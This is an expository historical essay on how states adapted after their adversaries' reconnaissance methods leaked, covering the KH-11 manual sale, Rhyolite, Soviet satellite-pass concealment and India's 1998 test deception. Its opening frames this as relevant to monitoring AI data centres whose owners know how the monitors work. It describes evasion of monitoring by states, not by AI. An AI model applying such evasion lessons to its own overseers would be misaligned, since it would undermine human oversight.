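# Leaked reconnaissance capabilities and how fast watched parties adapt

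## What does it mean for a way of watching to be compromised?

Governments learn a good deal about one another through collection methods, which are technical ways of gathering intelligence. Examples include cameras and radars in orbit, antennas that pick up radio signals, taps on undersea cables, and software that breaks into computers. A compromise occurs when the watched party learns of a collection method, through a spy, a leak, an official statement or its own discovery. A countermeasure is anything the watched party then does to make the method less useful, such as hiding, encrypting, moving or patching.

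How long a method stays useful after its workings have leaked depends on how soon the watched parties adopt countermeasures. The same question now comes up for artificial intelligence, where some proposals for limiting the most powerful systems depend on monitoring data centres whose owners would probably know how the monitors work.

### Imagery, signals and treaty monitoring

Imagery means pictures of the ground, taken with ordinary cameras or with radar. The United States first got them from orbit in August 1960 with CORONA, a satellite that sent its film back in a capsule. Richelson (2007), in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, notes that this one-day mission yielded more imagery of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 spy plane flights. CORONA covered wide swaths of territory, but its pictures were too coarse for much of what analysts wanted to know about weapons,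 and President Eisenhower approved a second satellite, GAMBIT, to take sharper ones. The usual measure of sharpness is ground resolution, roughly the size of the smallest object a picture can show.

Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications, radar and other electronic emissions. Collection from orbit began two months before the first CORONA film came back, when a small American payload called GRAB started picking up Soviet radar. Later satellites also intercepted communications and telemetry, the measurements that a missile under test radios to its engineers. These satellites need the target to transmit, so the target can go quiet or encrypt its signals, neither of which would stop a camera from photographing what is left in the open.

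National technical means is the arms-control term for a state's own satellites and sensors used to check a treaty. Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, says the phrase first appeared in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and calls it a polite way of saying "spy satellites". Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted the other's use of such means and promised not to interfere with them or impede them through deliberate concealment. Article V of the companion agreement on offensive missiles makes the same promises (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's concealment clause did not require changes to current construction or overhaul practices, so a factory that already worked under a roof could continue to do so.

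These treaties show that knowledge of a capability does not always lead to countermeasures. Both governments knew about the satellites and agreed to tolerate them. Some of that protection ended when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 4 February 2026. European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) lists the treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites among the losses. Some protection may remain. Krepon pointed out in 2010 that a 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests has the same wording and renews automatically every five years unless a party gives notice.

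### Denial and deception

Intelligence services divide countermeasures into denial, which hides true information from a collector, and deception, which feeds it false information. In *Strategic Denial and Deception*, Godson and Wirtz (2000) stress that the two usually go together, since a false story does not last long if the collector can easily see the truth. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history by a former CIA analyst who worked on the problem, defines deception slightly more broadly, to include true information selected or tailored to mislead.

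Bruce gives an example from Libya. In March 1990 a CIA analyst who had just taken a course on deception worked out that a fire at the Rabta chemical weapons plant had never happened. The Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. The plant was intact and still producing, and the agency had to correct its earlier reports. The staged fire depended on someone taking pictures of the plant and drawing the wrong conclusion from them, whereas simple denial would have meant keeping the plant out of the pictures altogether.

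Deception therefore requires more than concealment does. Godson and Wirtz list a feedback channel among the requirements for deception, so that the deceiver can find out how the target has interpreted the false information and adjust the story. A roof over a test stand hides it even if the owner never learns what the photo analysts concluded.

### Four things a watched party can learn

"They know about the satellite" can mean at least four things. The watched party may know that someone is watching it, what method they are using, how well the method works, or when and where it is in use.

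Suppose a country tests rocket engines at a plant, and a neighbour is watching. At first the plant's managers know only that the neighbour is oddly well informed. The source could be an informer, a telephone tap or a camera, so all they can do is be careful about everything. They tell fewer people, make fewer calls and postpone tests. These precautions slow the work and may still miss the actual source.

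Then they learn that the method is a camera in orbit, so they put a roof over the test stand and go back to using the telephone. If the method had been an antenna, they would have encrypted the engine's telemetry and left the stand in the open.

Next they learn that the camera's pictures show nothing smaller than a metre across. Fuel cans no longer need hiding, though trucks still do. The managers can also build a plywood engine that will pass for a real one, because they now know how good the fake has to be.

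Finally they learn that the satellite passes overhead at 10:40, which makes a roof unnecessary. The crew can wheel the engine into a shed at 10:30 and out again at 10:50. This takes almost no effort and works until the satellite changes its orbit or a second one arrives.

A watched party may learn these four things in a different order, and it can sometimes skip one. Thomson (1995), in *Satellite Vulnerability*, describes amateur astronomers who tracked classified American satellites in low orbit with stopwatches, star maps and personal computers. They could predict a pass to within a minute or so. By their count there were only about half a dozen large classified satellites in low orbit, and Thomson, a former CIA analyst, argued that a country could hide from them without working out which was which. It could assume that all of them took pictures and take cover for each one. On that argument,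 a country that knows the timetable has much less need to know the method and its quality, at least against satellites that keep to a steady orbit.

American secrecy rules separated some of the same items. The bare "fact of" satellite reconnaissance was classified until 1978. One security system, BYEMAN, protected the satellites' design, sensors and capabilities, and another, TALENT-KEYHOLE, protected the pictures. A 1967 memorandum in Richelson's collection of declassified papers, probably by a CIA official, recommended rethinking the policy, even to the point of admitting that American satellites had achieved a ground resolution of 3 to 10 feet. The admission would also have implied that the country needed no finer resolution, while anything finer stayed secret. The official was willing to give up the first two items, and a dated version of the third, to protect the current version.

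The first item was hardly a secret from the Soviet Union by then. In April 1962 the CIA's deputy director for intelligence had reviewed what Moscow knew about the programme, drawing on Soviet officials' statements, articles in the Soviet and American press, and what Soviet trackers could work out by observing the satellites in flight. By 1964 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was commenting on reconnaissance satellites. So the date the United States admitted something is a poor guide to when the Soviet Union learned it.

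### From compromise to countermeasure

It helps to break the response into five events:

1. The compromise: the watched party obtains information about the method.
2. Belief: the watched party understands the information and accepts it as true.
3. Decision: someone with authority orders a response.
4. Countermeasure in use: the roof is up, the encryption is on, the crew has started wheeling the engine indoors.
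5. Noticing: the watcher realises that something has changed.

Adaptation lag is the time from the compromise (the first event) to the first use of a countermeasure (the fourth). It doesn't measure how well the countermeasure works. A watched party can respond quickly but so weakly that the method keeps working. If the watched party never responds, the lag has no end date, and we can say only that it was longer than the period on record.

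The second event is easy to overlook because, in hindsight, the information was true, but at the time it may look like a trick. Thomson calls espionage "powerful but chancy", since the other side may be feeding the spy disinformation, and finds a similar problem with press leaks, where a reader has to choose between conflicting stories. There was reason for such suspicion. Notes of an October 1960 meeting on SAMOS, an early Air Force reconnaissance satellite, record a suggestion to mislead both the American public and the Soviet Union by reporting failures when the satellite had succeeded. Two years earlier, the magazine *Aviation Week* had printed an article on satellite reconnaissance, and a CIA official who checked it against the real CORONA programme judged it a clever mix of a few facts with speculation and obvious deduction. A reader in Moscow, who couldn't make that check, would have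 had much more trouble telling which parts were true.

India's nuclear tests of 1998 illustrate the timeline of a compromise, though many of the dates are missing. In late 1995 American intelligence detected preparations for a test at the Pokhran site, and Washington protested to the Indian government. Best (1998) says in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for the US Congress, that the protest may have given India some insight into what American intelligence could detect. That would make it a compromise by official statement. A new government took office in late March 1998, and India went to great lengths to avoid preparations that satellites would readily detect. It seems to have used deception as well. According to Clark (2021), activity at the Chandipur missile range, more than a thousand miles away, was meant to draw satellite coverage away from Pokhran. American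 agencies learned of the tests when India confirmed them on 11 May.

About two and a half years passed between the compromise and its discovery. India adapted at some point in that period, but Best's report gives no date for when India understood what the protest had revealed or when it first changed its procedures. It is also unclear whether India had a test to hide for most of that time, so a late change in procedures would not necessarily mean that India was slow to learn.

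This pattern of missing dates is common. Outsiders can usually date a publication or a public official statement to the day. They can sometimes date a secret betrayal, if the spy is caught and a court hears the details. They can date a countermeasure when it is visible, such as a new roof or a software update. When the watched government came to believe the information and when it decided to act tend to stay secret until archives open or someone defects. When the watcher noticed is usually recorded in its own classified files, especially its damage assessment, the official study of what a compromise revealed and what harm it did.

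Watchers can also notice a deception very late. Bruce describes how the Soviet Union disguised deep underground command posts near Moscow, at Chekov and Sharapovo, as research facilities. A US Air Force group identified them only in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of satellite pictures.

Using the wrong date can badly distort the lag. Suppose that in March 2001 a spy sells the satellite's manual to the managers of the plant in the forest, who put up the roof that October. The neighbour's analysts notice in March 2003 that the engines have vanished, and the neighbour catches the spy in 2004. The true lag is seven months, but counting from the sale to the analysts' discovery gives two years. Anyone who dates the compromise from the arrest will find that the roof went up first, and may decide that the spy had nothing to do with it. Even correct dates don't prove that the compromise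 caused the change, because the managers might have built the roof to keep off the rain.

### Betrayal to one state, publication to all

American prosecutors have argued that leakers are potentially worse than spies, because a spy normally informs one government while a newspaper or website informs everybody. *Leakers May Be Worse Than Spies, Gov't Says* (Aftergood, 2019) reports the argument from the case of Daniel Hale, who was accused of leaking classified information. Prosecutors told the court that a leak on the internet gives every country access to the compromised intelligence. The government had said much the same in 2011, in its case against the former CIA officer Jeffrey Sterling. The argument is sound about how many parties could adapt, but prosecutors made it to preserve the charges, and it omits a consideration that points the other way.

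When the press reveals a method, its owner knows at once that it is compromised and can distrust what it collects, change the method or start on a replacement. If someone secretly sells the method to another state, the owner may keep using it for years without knowing. The state that bought the secret can use that time to deceive the owner, which works best while the owner still trusts the source. A secret betrayal to one state could therefore do more damage than publication to every state, if that one state is the target that matters.

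Owners eventually plan around such losses. Between 1982 and 1983, a team from three American intelligence agencies studied several spy cases that had exposed satellite systems to the Soviet Union. According to Bruce, officials concluded from the espionage and from serious press leaks that Moscow already understood the standard collection methods well, and they pushed for new ones under tighter secrecy. RAND's *Media Leaks Hinder Intelligence Gathering* (2007) argues, however, that some losses from press leaks are permanent and that others can be recovered only in part or at great cost.

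Publicity can also change whether a watched party responds, even when the party learns nothing new from it. In August 1960 an American intelligence estimate concluded that openly acknowledging the reconnaissance satellites would compel the Soviet Union to react. Richard Leghorn, whose company built the CORONA camera, had argued the reverse a year earlier. He thought secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, and that this was the worst way to present them to a government that might try to stop them.

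## What did watched states do once they knew what imaging satellites could see?

In early 1978 the Soviet Union bought the technical manual for the KH-11, then the newest American imaging satellite. A court later established the exact dates of the sale, and American officials told *The Washington Post* about a Soviet response within nine months of it. Few other leaks and the responses to them can both be dated, even roughly.

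### The KH-11 and its manual

According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, the United States launched the first KH-11 on 19 December 1976. Analysts had waited days or weeks for film from earlier satellites. *Intersections in real time*, Dwayne Day's two-part history in The Space Review, reports that in August 1968 a CORONA satellite photographed clear signs that Soviet forces were about to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film came back after they had invaded. The KH-11 used electronic light sensors instead of film and sent its pictures to a ground station outside Washington almost at once. On President Carter's first full day in office, the acting head of the CIA showed him satellite pictures of his inauguration the day before.

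Parts of the design may also have disguised the satellite's purpose. It had no film capsules to drop. The second part of Day's history explains that it sent its pictures to a relay satellite on a frequency that does not penetrate the atmosphere, so nobody on the ground could intercept them. Covault, a former space technology editor of *Aviation Week*, writes in his memoir *The Inside Story* that it also flew about 150 miles higher than the film satellites then in use. A Soviet tracking station would have found a very large satellite that did few of the things known camera satellites did.

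William Kampiles joined the CIA in March 1977 as a junior watch officer, monitoring incoming reports from around the world, and left that November. A copy of the KH-11 satellite manual, number 155, sat in a file near his desk. According to *United States v. Kampiles* (1979), the Seventh Circuit's ruling on his appeal, the prosecution proved that on 23 February 1978, in Athens, he gave the cover page, table of contents and first section to Michael Zavali, a Soviet military attaché and intelligence officer. He handed over the other seven sections on 2 March, and Zavali paid him $3,000.

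The CIA heard about Zavali from Kampiles, who wrote to a former colleague that he had met a Soviet agent and strung him along, apparently hoping the agency would hire him as a double agent. FBI agents questioned him in August, he confessed on the 15th, and they arrested him two days later. *Soviets Allegedly Got Spy Satellite Manuel* (Marro, 1978) reported that the CIA realised the manual was missing only after that questioning. *CIA Employee Convicted of Espionage* (Zimmer, 1978) reported that the agency had made 350 copies of the manual and could not find sixteen others. A jury convicted Kampiles on 17 November, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

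The trial also produced some evidence of when the Soviets accepted the manual as genuine. Zimmer reports that the prosecution's experts said Soviet officers never paid for a document until they had verified it. If so, the Soviets accepted the manual within about ten days at most, because Kampiles had his money before he flew home on 5 March. But the defence produced a CIA manual that described cash as a common lure for recruits, so the payment is weaker evidence of verification than the prosecution suggested. According to the U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings (1980), the Soviets could probably also have used their large ground stations for observing satellites to check whether the manual matched the object in orbit or was an American plant.

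### What Soviet forces reportedly did next

The account of the Soviet response comes mainly from Wilson's *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (1978), published in *The Washington Post* on 23 November, six days after the verdict. Unnamed officials told Wilson that the Soviets had "misclassified" the KH-11 as a satellite without a camera. Soviet forces normally hid sensitive equipment when a camera satellite passed over, but they had not hidden it from the KH-11, which had photographed the uncovered equipment for more than a year. The officials said that since getting the manual, the Soviets had been moving some weapons out of the camera's range when the satellite passed over certain points.

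By that account, adaptation took at most nine months, counting from the first delivery in Athens to the article. It may have taken much less time, since Wilson gives no date for the first concealment.

There is one other account of the misclassification, from Covault of *Aviation Week*. He and a colleague worked out what the new satellite was within weeks of its launch, using its orbit, the size of its rocket and tips from engineers and military personnel. Before publishing, Covault took the story to General David Jones at the Pentagon. The magazine held the story after Jones told him that the Soviets, according to their intercepted conversations, had mistaken the new satellite for an advanced weather satellite. Jones said they were leaving missile silo doors open and new aircraft uncovered during its passes, and that the United States was seeing details of the warheads on Soviet intercontinental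 missiles for the first time.

Covault's account supports the officials in the *Post*, but only for part of the period they described. He recalls getting the story in about January 1977, so the intercepts can only show what the Soviets thought in the satellite's first weeks. They had another year to change their minds before Kampiles reached Athens. Jones also wanted the magazine to stay silent, and Covault published his recollection nearly forty years later. The *U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings* concluded in 1980 that nobody outside the two countries' intelligence services could judge the claim. The Soviets probably misread the satellite at first, but it is much less certain that they were still misreading it in February 1978.

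Many intelligence specialists attributed the concealment to the manual, but Wilson's officials stressed that they couldn't be sure it was the only reason. Some of the weapons were mobile anyway, and Wilson names the SS-20, a missile on a mobile launcher, and the Backfire bomber as examples that could easily move out of a satellite's view.

Other information about the KH-11 came out between the sale and the article. The FBI's complaint against Kampiles in August gave the title of the manual. *Aviation Week* ran its first KH-11 story on 28 August, and on 1 October President Carter publicly acknowledged that the United States had photographic reconnaissance satellites. Soviet intelligence learned little from these disclosures beyond what it had already bought, but they could still have mattered inside the Soviet armed forces. When Covault told the White House that the magazine would now publish,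 Admiral Dan Murphy of the National Security Council staff objected that the Soviets might not have distributed the manual widely among their own military. An intelligence service that buys a secret has its own reasons to restrict who sees it, and the commanders of a missile regiment can't hide it from a satellite they have never heard of.

American officials also disagreed about how much the loss mattered. Intelligence professionals called it a disaster. Carter's officials, who hoped to persuade the Senate to approve a new arms treaty, called it a major security breach but said the United States could still verify the agreement. Both could be right, because they had different targets in mind. The treaty limited intercontinental missiles and submarines, and the Soviets could not move a silo or a submarine under construction each time a satellite passed. The United States could therefore still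 count silos, but the Soviets could easily block the close-up views of warheads that Jones had described to Covault by shutting the silo doors.

### Hiding on a timetable

The manual reached a military that had been hiding from satellites for more than a decade. *The Concealment of Air Defense Sites from Satellite Reconnaissance* (Sozinov, 1974) describes how this was supposed to work. Sozinov, a Soviet air defence general, wrote the article in 1966 for a secret military journal, drawing on the experience of the air defence district around Moscow. The CIA obtained it and circulated a translation in August 1974.

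The system began with forecasts of when each satellite would pass over a given place, which Soviet stations could calculate days ahead because they tracked satellites continuously. Sozinov wanted the main command posts to have these forecasts up to three days in advance, large units two days and smaller units at least one. Each warning would give the date, time and altitude of the pass and the points on the ground below. When a camera satellite came over, troops would cover their equipment and keep people and vehicles still, while others staged movement at dummy positions. For satellites that detected radar signals, crews would switch off every radar they did not need for combat duty and turn on obsolete ones at the dummy sites.

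Sozinov acknowledged that roads gave away every large air defence site and that attempts to hide long stretches of them mostly failed. Inflatable dummies and repainting equipment for summer and winter were expensive, and an observer on the ground might spot the dummies in peacetime. Restrictions on radar made new equipment harder to operate and reduced the units' readiness. He complained that the troops still lacked good camouflage materials. Some of what he describes is plainly a proposal. The article is good evidence that a warning routine existed around Moscow by 1966, but weaker evidence that units elsewhere followed it.

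Some of his facts about American satellites were also wrong or at least out of date. He attributed the pictures to Samos, a programme whose first camera systems the United States had cancelled several years earlier. But he put the resolution at one to two metres, which falls within the 3 to 10 feet that the CIA considered admitting in its 1967 memorandum. The programme's name hardly mattered for his purposes, because a unit needed to know when to pull the covers over and roughly what size of object to hide.

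The Americans used the same countermeasure. Wilson cites a book about the *Glomar Explorer*, the ship the CIA sent to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The crew waited until Soviet satellites had passed out of photographic range before using the main crane to lower a cable through the ship's bottom.

This history helps explain why the Soviet Union could respond quickly in 1978. Its trackers already knew the KH-11's orbit, and units near sensitive sites already had drills for satellite passes. In principle, it only had to reclassify the KH-11 from a harmless object to an imaging satellite. A country without trackers, warning messages or trained crews would have needed much longer to make use of the same manual.

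The misclassification, if it happened, also shows the weakness of hiding only from selected satellites. Soviet forces hid from the satellites they believed carried cameras, so a single wrong entry on their list would leave everything beneath that satellite's path exposed. Thomson's advice to assume that every large satellite takes pictures would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have interrupted the air defence force's radar operations and crew training more often.

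### A published photograph

In 1984 the quality of the KH-11's pictures became public. Samuel Morison, an analyst at a US Navy intelligence centre, saw satellite photographs on a colleague's desk that showed a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction at a Black Sea shipyard. He cut off the borders, which carried secrecy markings, and posted the pictures to the editor of *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine he hoped to work for. The magazine printed them within days and passed them to other news organisations, and *The Washington Post* ran one on 8 August. The FBI arrested Morison on 1 October. The Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morison* (1988).

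At the trial, defence witnesses testified that the photographs and the other secret papers in the case could neither harm the United States nor help the Soviet Union, and government witnesses testified the opposite. On Soviet adaptation, the defence had the better case, at least for the photographs, because the Soviet Union had already had the satellite's manual for six years and could not move a half-built aircraft carrier. The court's account of the case mentions no Soviet countermeasure. For countries that had never seen the manual, the photographs did reveal what an American satellite could make out in a shipyard.

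President Trump made a similar disclosure in August 2019, when he released a very detailed satellite photograph of an Iranian rocket launch site. The Space Review notes that amateur observers very quickly identified the satellite. Iran could therefore see how detailed the satellite's pictures were and find its schedule on the internet.

### India's two attempts

India had much less to hide than the Soviet Union did, since it only needed to conceal one operation at one test site until the bombs went off. Thomson expected that the main work in setting up a satellite warning service would be training people to take the right measures when warned. That is manageable for a small, hand-picked crew at a single site.

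When American officials protested to India in December 1995, they also revealed some of their satellite evidence. Burr (2013), in a collection of declassified State Department records, describes a telegram of 10 December that ordered the embassy to express "grave concerns" about a possible nuclear test. Within days Ambassador Frank Wisner met A. N. Varma, the principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, and showed him a satellite photograph of the Pokhran site. According to Clark, Wisner did so because the Indians had asked why Washington expected a test. The photograph showed the movement of vehicles and equipment that had alerted the analysts. On 15 December *The New York Times* reported the American suspicions, which the State Department had wanted to keep quiet.

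India thus learned that satellites were watching Pokhran, saw a sample of their pictures, and found out which activities had given it away. Clark thinks this helped the Indian government understand very well which signs American analysts looked for. The analysts were less sure what they were seeing. In emails from that week, they discussed cables at the site that seemed to change shape from one picture to the next, and one analyst described the imagery "as clear as mud". An Indian engineer who knew what was on the ground could have learned more from the photograph than the Americans intended.

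India did not hide its test preparations effectively at first. The Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998) records that reconnaissance photographs again revealed preparations for a test at Pokhran in October 1996, ten months after Wisner's visit. India decided against testing and cleared the site by mid-December. Its crews may have hidden the preparations badly, or the government may not yet have told them to hide anything.

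By the spring of 1998 India had a routine for hiding its nuclear test preparations from satellites. Clark describes crews who worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its previous parking place by dawn. They hid the shafts under camouflage netting and the sensor cables under sand and local plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, claiming to attend conferences, and wore army fatigues at the site to look like the troops who maintained the range. On the radio, one shaft was called "White House" and another "Taj Mahal". India also staged a decoy at the Chandipur missile range. It prepared to fire a Trishul, a short-range anti-aircraft missile of little interest to Washington, and brought in extra equipment to make it look like a test of the longer-range Agni.

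Some of these measures owed more to the 1995 photograph than others. India did not need American help to know when satellites came over. An expert interviewed by The Week (2018) said it was possible to compute when a satellite would pass over a region. A few days after the tests, the Indian physicist R. R. Subramanian gave the same explanation in *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998). He thought India merely had to move people and materials while the satellites were imaging other places. Returning a bulldozer to exactly the same spot is a more specific measure, because it defeats an analyst who compares one day's picture with the next, as the Americans had done to follow the cables in 1995. The influence of Wisner's photograph is easier to believe here. However, Burr says India had also learned from "other earlier episodes", so even these habits may have had more than one origin.

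It is also hard to say how much the concealment contributed to the American surprise. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that India had chosen a season of frequent sandstorms, which would have blocked the satellites' view whatever the crews did with their equipment. Diamond also reports that the CIA gave India a fairly low priority, even though the incoming government had publicly promised to develop the country's nuclear capability. Burr adds that many American specialists, especially at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had a low opinion of India's ability to carry out a test.

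According to Diamond, satellites picked up the first clear signs of a test late on Sunday night, hours before the explosions on Monday 11 May. Recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the analysts responsible for India were on alert.

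## Did the betrayal of listening satellites lead the Soviet Union to encrypt its missile tests?

India's crews at Pokhran had to move or cover their equipment every day to hide it from cameras. A country can hide from a listening satellite more easily by encrypting its signals, which protects them at all hours, even if it doesn't know where the satellite is.

The Soviet Union began encrypting some of the telemetry from its missile tests in the 1970s. American intelligence picked up the first signs of encryption in 1974, before two young Californians, Christopher Boyce and Andrew Daulton Lee, began selling Soviet agents the secrets of an American listening satellite called Rhyolite. Popular accounts often date the change to mid-1977 and blame the two men.

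### What telemetry reveals about a missile

Engineers can't count on recovering a test missile in one piece, so it radios its measurements to them in flight. *Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004), a history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), lists what a missile typically measures, including propellant use, pressure in the tanks and combustion chamber, turbine speed, valve positions, acceleration and vibration. Instruments convert each measurement into an electrical signal, and a transmitter combines these signals into one radio signal with many channels.

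An analyst who intercepts the signal can separate the channels and plot each one against time. A sudden step may mean that something has switched on, and a slow slope may be a battery running down. But the channels carry no labels. According to *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a later NSA booklet, analysts had to confirm that the signal was telemetry, match it to a particular test, work out what the test was for, and assign each channel to the right instrument before they could use the data.

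After that, much of the work is basic physics. Above the atmosphere, the acceleration that a missile's instruments record equals the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass. If analysts estimate the thrust from chamber pressure and fuel flow, they can calculate the mass. For example, a thrust of 100,000 newtons and a reading of 20 metres per second squared give a mass of 5,000 kilograms.

The same channel shows the missile's stages, because the reading falls to almost nothing when one stage burns out and jumps when the next ignites. The mass left after the last main stage drops away is roughly the throw-weight, the total load the missile can send towards its targets. On a missile with several warheads, a small powered vehicle releases them one at a time. It gets lighter with each release, so the same thrust produces a little more acceleration.

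Arms control made these numbers politically important. Johnson (1998) points out in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a declassified NSA history, that photographs could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, also defined missile types largely by range and payload, and American officials needed telemetry to check both.

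### Ground stations and Rhyolite

The United States had been listening to Soviet missile tests since the 1950s. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* describes stations in Turkey by 1956, in Iran and on Shemya Island, Alaska, from 1958, and later in Pakistan and Japan. Aircraft and ships collected signals near the Kamchatka peninsula and in the Pacific, where the test warheads came down.

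The ground stations depended on their host countries. The United States had to leave its Pakistani site by 1970, after the lease ran out. Work in Turkey stopped for three years from 1975 because of an American arms embargo, and the revolution in Iran closed the CIA's sites there in 1979.

The curve of the earth also hid the start of each flight. For a station at sea level, 1,000 kilometres from the launch pad, a missile comes over the horizon only when it is about 80 kilometres up. Its first stage may have nearly finished burning by then. A station on a mountain can pick up the missile somewhat earlier.

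Rhyolite avoided this problem by listening from above. Lindsey (1979), in *Soviet Spies Got Data on Satellites Intended for Monitoring Arms Pact* in *The New York Times*, reported that the satellites stayed about 22,000 miles above Asia and carried a network of antennas to pick up telemetry. From there, a satellite has the launch pad in view from the moment of ignition. But it is also about 35 times farther away than the station in the example above, so the signal it receives is more than a thousand times weaker. Lindsey says that the satellites monitored Chinese missile tests too, and that the CIA had a second working system called Argus.

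### What Boyce and Lee sold

Boyce was a clerk at TRW, the California company that developed Rhyolite and Argus for the CIA. He worked in the communications vault, handling coded messages between the plant and CIA headquarters. He and Lee, a boyhood friend, admitted selling documents to Soviet agents in Mexico and Vienna from April 1975 to December 1976. According to transcripts of their debriefings, which Lindsey obtained, the documents gave technical specifications, operating characteristics and other details of both systems.

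The authorities arrested both men in January 1977, and juries in Los Angeles convicted them that spring. Prosecutors alleged that the men had sold thousands of classified documents but discussed only one in court, a study of Pyramider, a satellite the CIA had considered for relaying messages from its spies abroad but never built. The National Security Council and the Justice Department kept Rhyolite and Argus out of the trials, and the public learned of the loss from Lindsey's article two years later. By then Moscow already knew about Rhyolite, though secrecy might still have kept it from China.

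Lee argued in his defence that Boyce had told him they were working for the CIA, feeding the Soviets false information. Soviet intelligence officers also had to consider whether the documents were a CIA deception before they acted on them.

A British case makes the date of the compromise less certain. Geoffrey Prime, a Russian-language specialist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1968 and left the agency in 1977. He pleaded guilty in 1982, and the court heard part of the case in secret. Writers on intelligence often say that he, too, revealed secrets about American signals satellites, but there is much less public evidence of what he disclosed about them, and when, than there is for Boyce and Lee.

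### When the encryption began

Lindsey's article is an early source for the mid-1977 date. He writes that the Soviet Union began encoding its telemetry about six months after the arrests. He doesn't name a missile, and he leaves open whether the encoding was related to the betrayal of the satellites.

Johnson's history gives an earlier date, 1974, when the United States first intercepted evidence of a Soviet "telemetry encryption capability". Johnson says the Soviet Union only ever used encryption for some missile programmes. Censors removed the name of the missile that used it most from the history.

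The Soviet Union must have been working on encryption by 1974 at the latest, because someone had to design and build the equipment before the Americans could pick up signs of it. Boyce and Lee didn't make their first sale until April 1975. However, Johnson doesn't describe the 1974 intercept, and being able to encrypt a test flight is not quite the same as having done it.

An early public accusation of encryption concerned the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that the Soviets had reportedly encrypted the missile's test data, citing a December 1977 magazine article by Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense. The paper also says that American analysts later decoded SS-20 telemetry and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds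 of ballast and could reach intercontinental range if fuel replaced the ballast. If the analysts did break the encryption, the countermeasure failed, at least for a time. The State Department told the Senate in February 1978 that Soviet encoding had not prevented the United States from checking compliance with the first SALT agreement.

The next reports concern the SS-18, the largest Soviet intercontinental missile. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (Kaiser, 1979), a report in *The Washington Post*, lists encoded tests on 29 July 1978, on 21 December 1978 and in April 1979. In each test, the Soviets encrypted the data from the re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead back into the atmosphere. Johnson also dates the first encryption of re-entry data to 1978, although the missile's name is again missing.

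Kaiser wrote that the Soviets had left their test data uncoded until July 1978. That can't be true of every missile, because the Heritage Foundation and the State Department were discussing encoded telemetry before then. Kaiser may have meant only the SS-18, or only re-entry data.

The Soviet Union therefore seems to have expanded its encryption in steps, from the first signs in 1974 to the SS-20 by late 1977 and the SS-18's re-entry data in 1978. By 1984, American complaints covered three more missiles: the SS-24, the SS-25 and the submarine-launched SS-N-20.

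### Could the betrayal have sped it up?

The encryption programme existed before Boyce and Lee's first sale, so they can't have started it. They could still have given Soviet officials a reason to extend it, and the record from 1977 onwards is compatible with that. If the mid-1977 step was a response to their documents, the Soviet Union took a little over two years to adapt, counting from April 1975. Lindsey's article counts its six months from the arrests, when Moscow had already had some of the documents for well over a year.

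The arrests could have influenced when the Soviet Union encrypted its telemetry. While Boyce was still at TRW, a sudden change in Soviet telemetry might have led the CIA to look for a spy. Once he was in custody, the Soviet Union had less reason to avoid encryption. This is only a plausible guess about how an intelligence service would behave.

The Soviet Union also had reasons to encrypt that did not involve a spy, since it could see some of the Americans who were listening. The Space Review describes small US Navy ships that often shadowed Soviet space-tracking vessels in the Pacific, and the Soviets can hardly have missed them. The re-entry data that the Soviets encrypted in 1978 came from a part of the flight that American ships, aircraft and the Shemya station had covered for years. If the Soviets had been worried mainly about Rhyolite, one might expect them to start by encrypting data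 from the first minutes of flight, which the ground stations could not hear. The public record has too many deletions to test this properly.

Encryption also fitted a broader Soviet effort. Harris's *Breakout*, a secret 1976 Rand Corporation draft that the US government released in 2025, describes a nationwide programme to control radio emissions and hide activity from observation. The programme began between 1969 and 1971, several years before Boyce took anything out of the vault.

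Harris thought that Soviet intelligence could also learn about American satellites by intercepting calls made by the companies that built them. The companies used ordinary commercial telephone lines, which relied partly on microwave links open to interception. When the first HEXAGON camera satellite went up in 1971, the Soviet warning service immediately knew its basic mission and the width of its pictures, and Soviet conversations intercepted by the NSA suggested prior knowledge. Harris also reported solid evidence that Soviet intelligence should thoroughly understand one of the American satellites that intercepted communications. Censors removed the satellite's name, so it is unclear whether it was Rhyolite, but some American analysts believed that Moscow knew about a secret listening satellite before Boyce or Lee was arrested.

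Arms-control bargaining may also have played a part. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report from the time, notes that the December 1978 test of the SS-18 took place while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was meeting the Soviets about SALT II. That timing would have suited a government that wanted to find out how much encryption Washington would tolerate. But an American source told Kaiser that the Soviets were running the series of tests because they had been having trouble with the missile's single large warhead.

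Encryption is also a slightly odd response to a secretly purchased satellite manual, because the United States would notice at once that it could no longer read the signals. Harris worried more that the Soviets would quietly keep transmitting and feed false information to a satellite they understood. But fake telemetry would have been harder to produce than a fake radio conversation, because Soviet engineers needed the real measurements from the same flight.

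The emissions programme and the visible American collectors are enough to explain why encryption began. Boyce and Lee may have influenced how far it spread after 1976, but the evidence for that is mostly the order of events.

### Bargaining over telemetry

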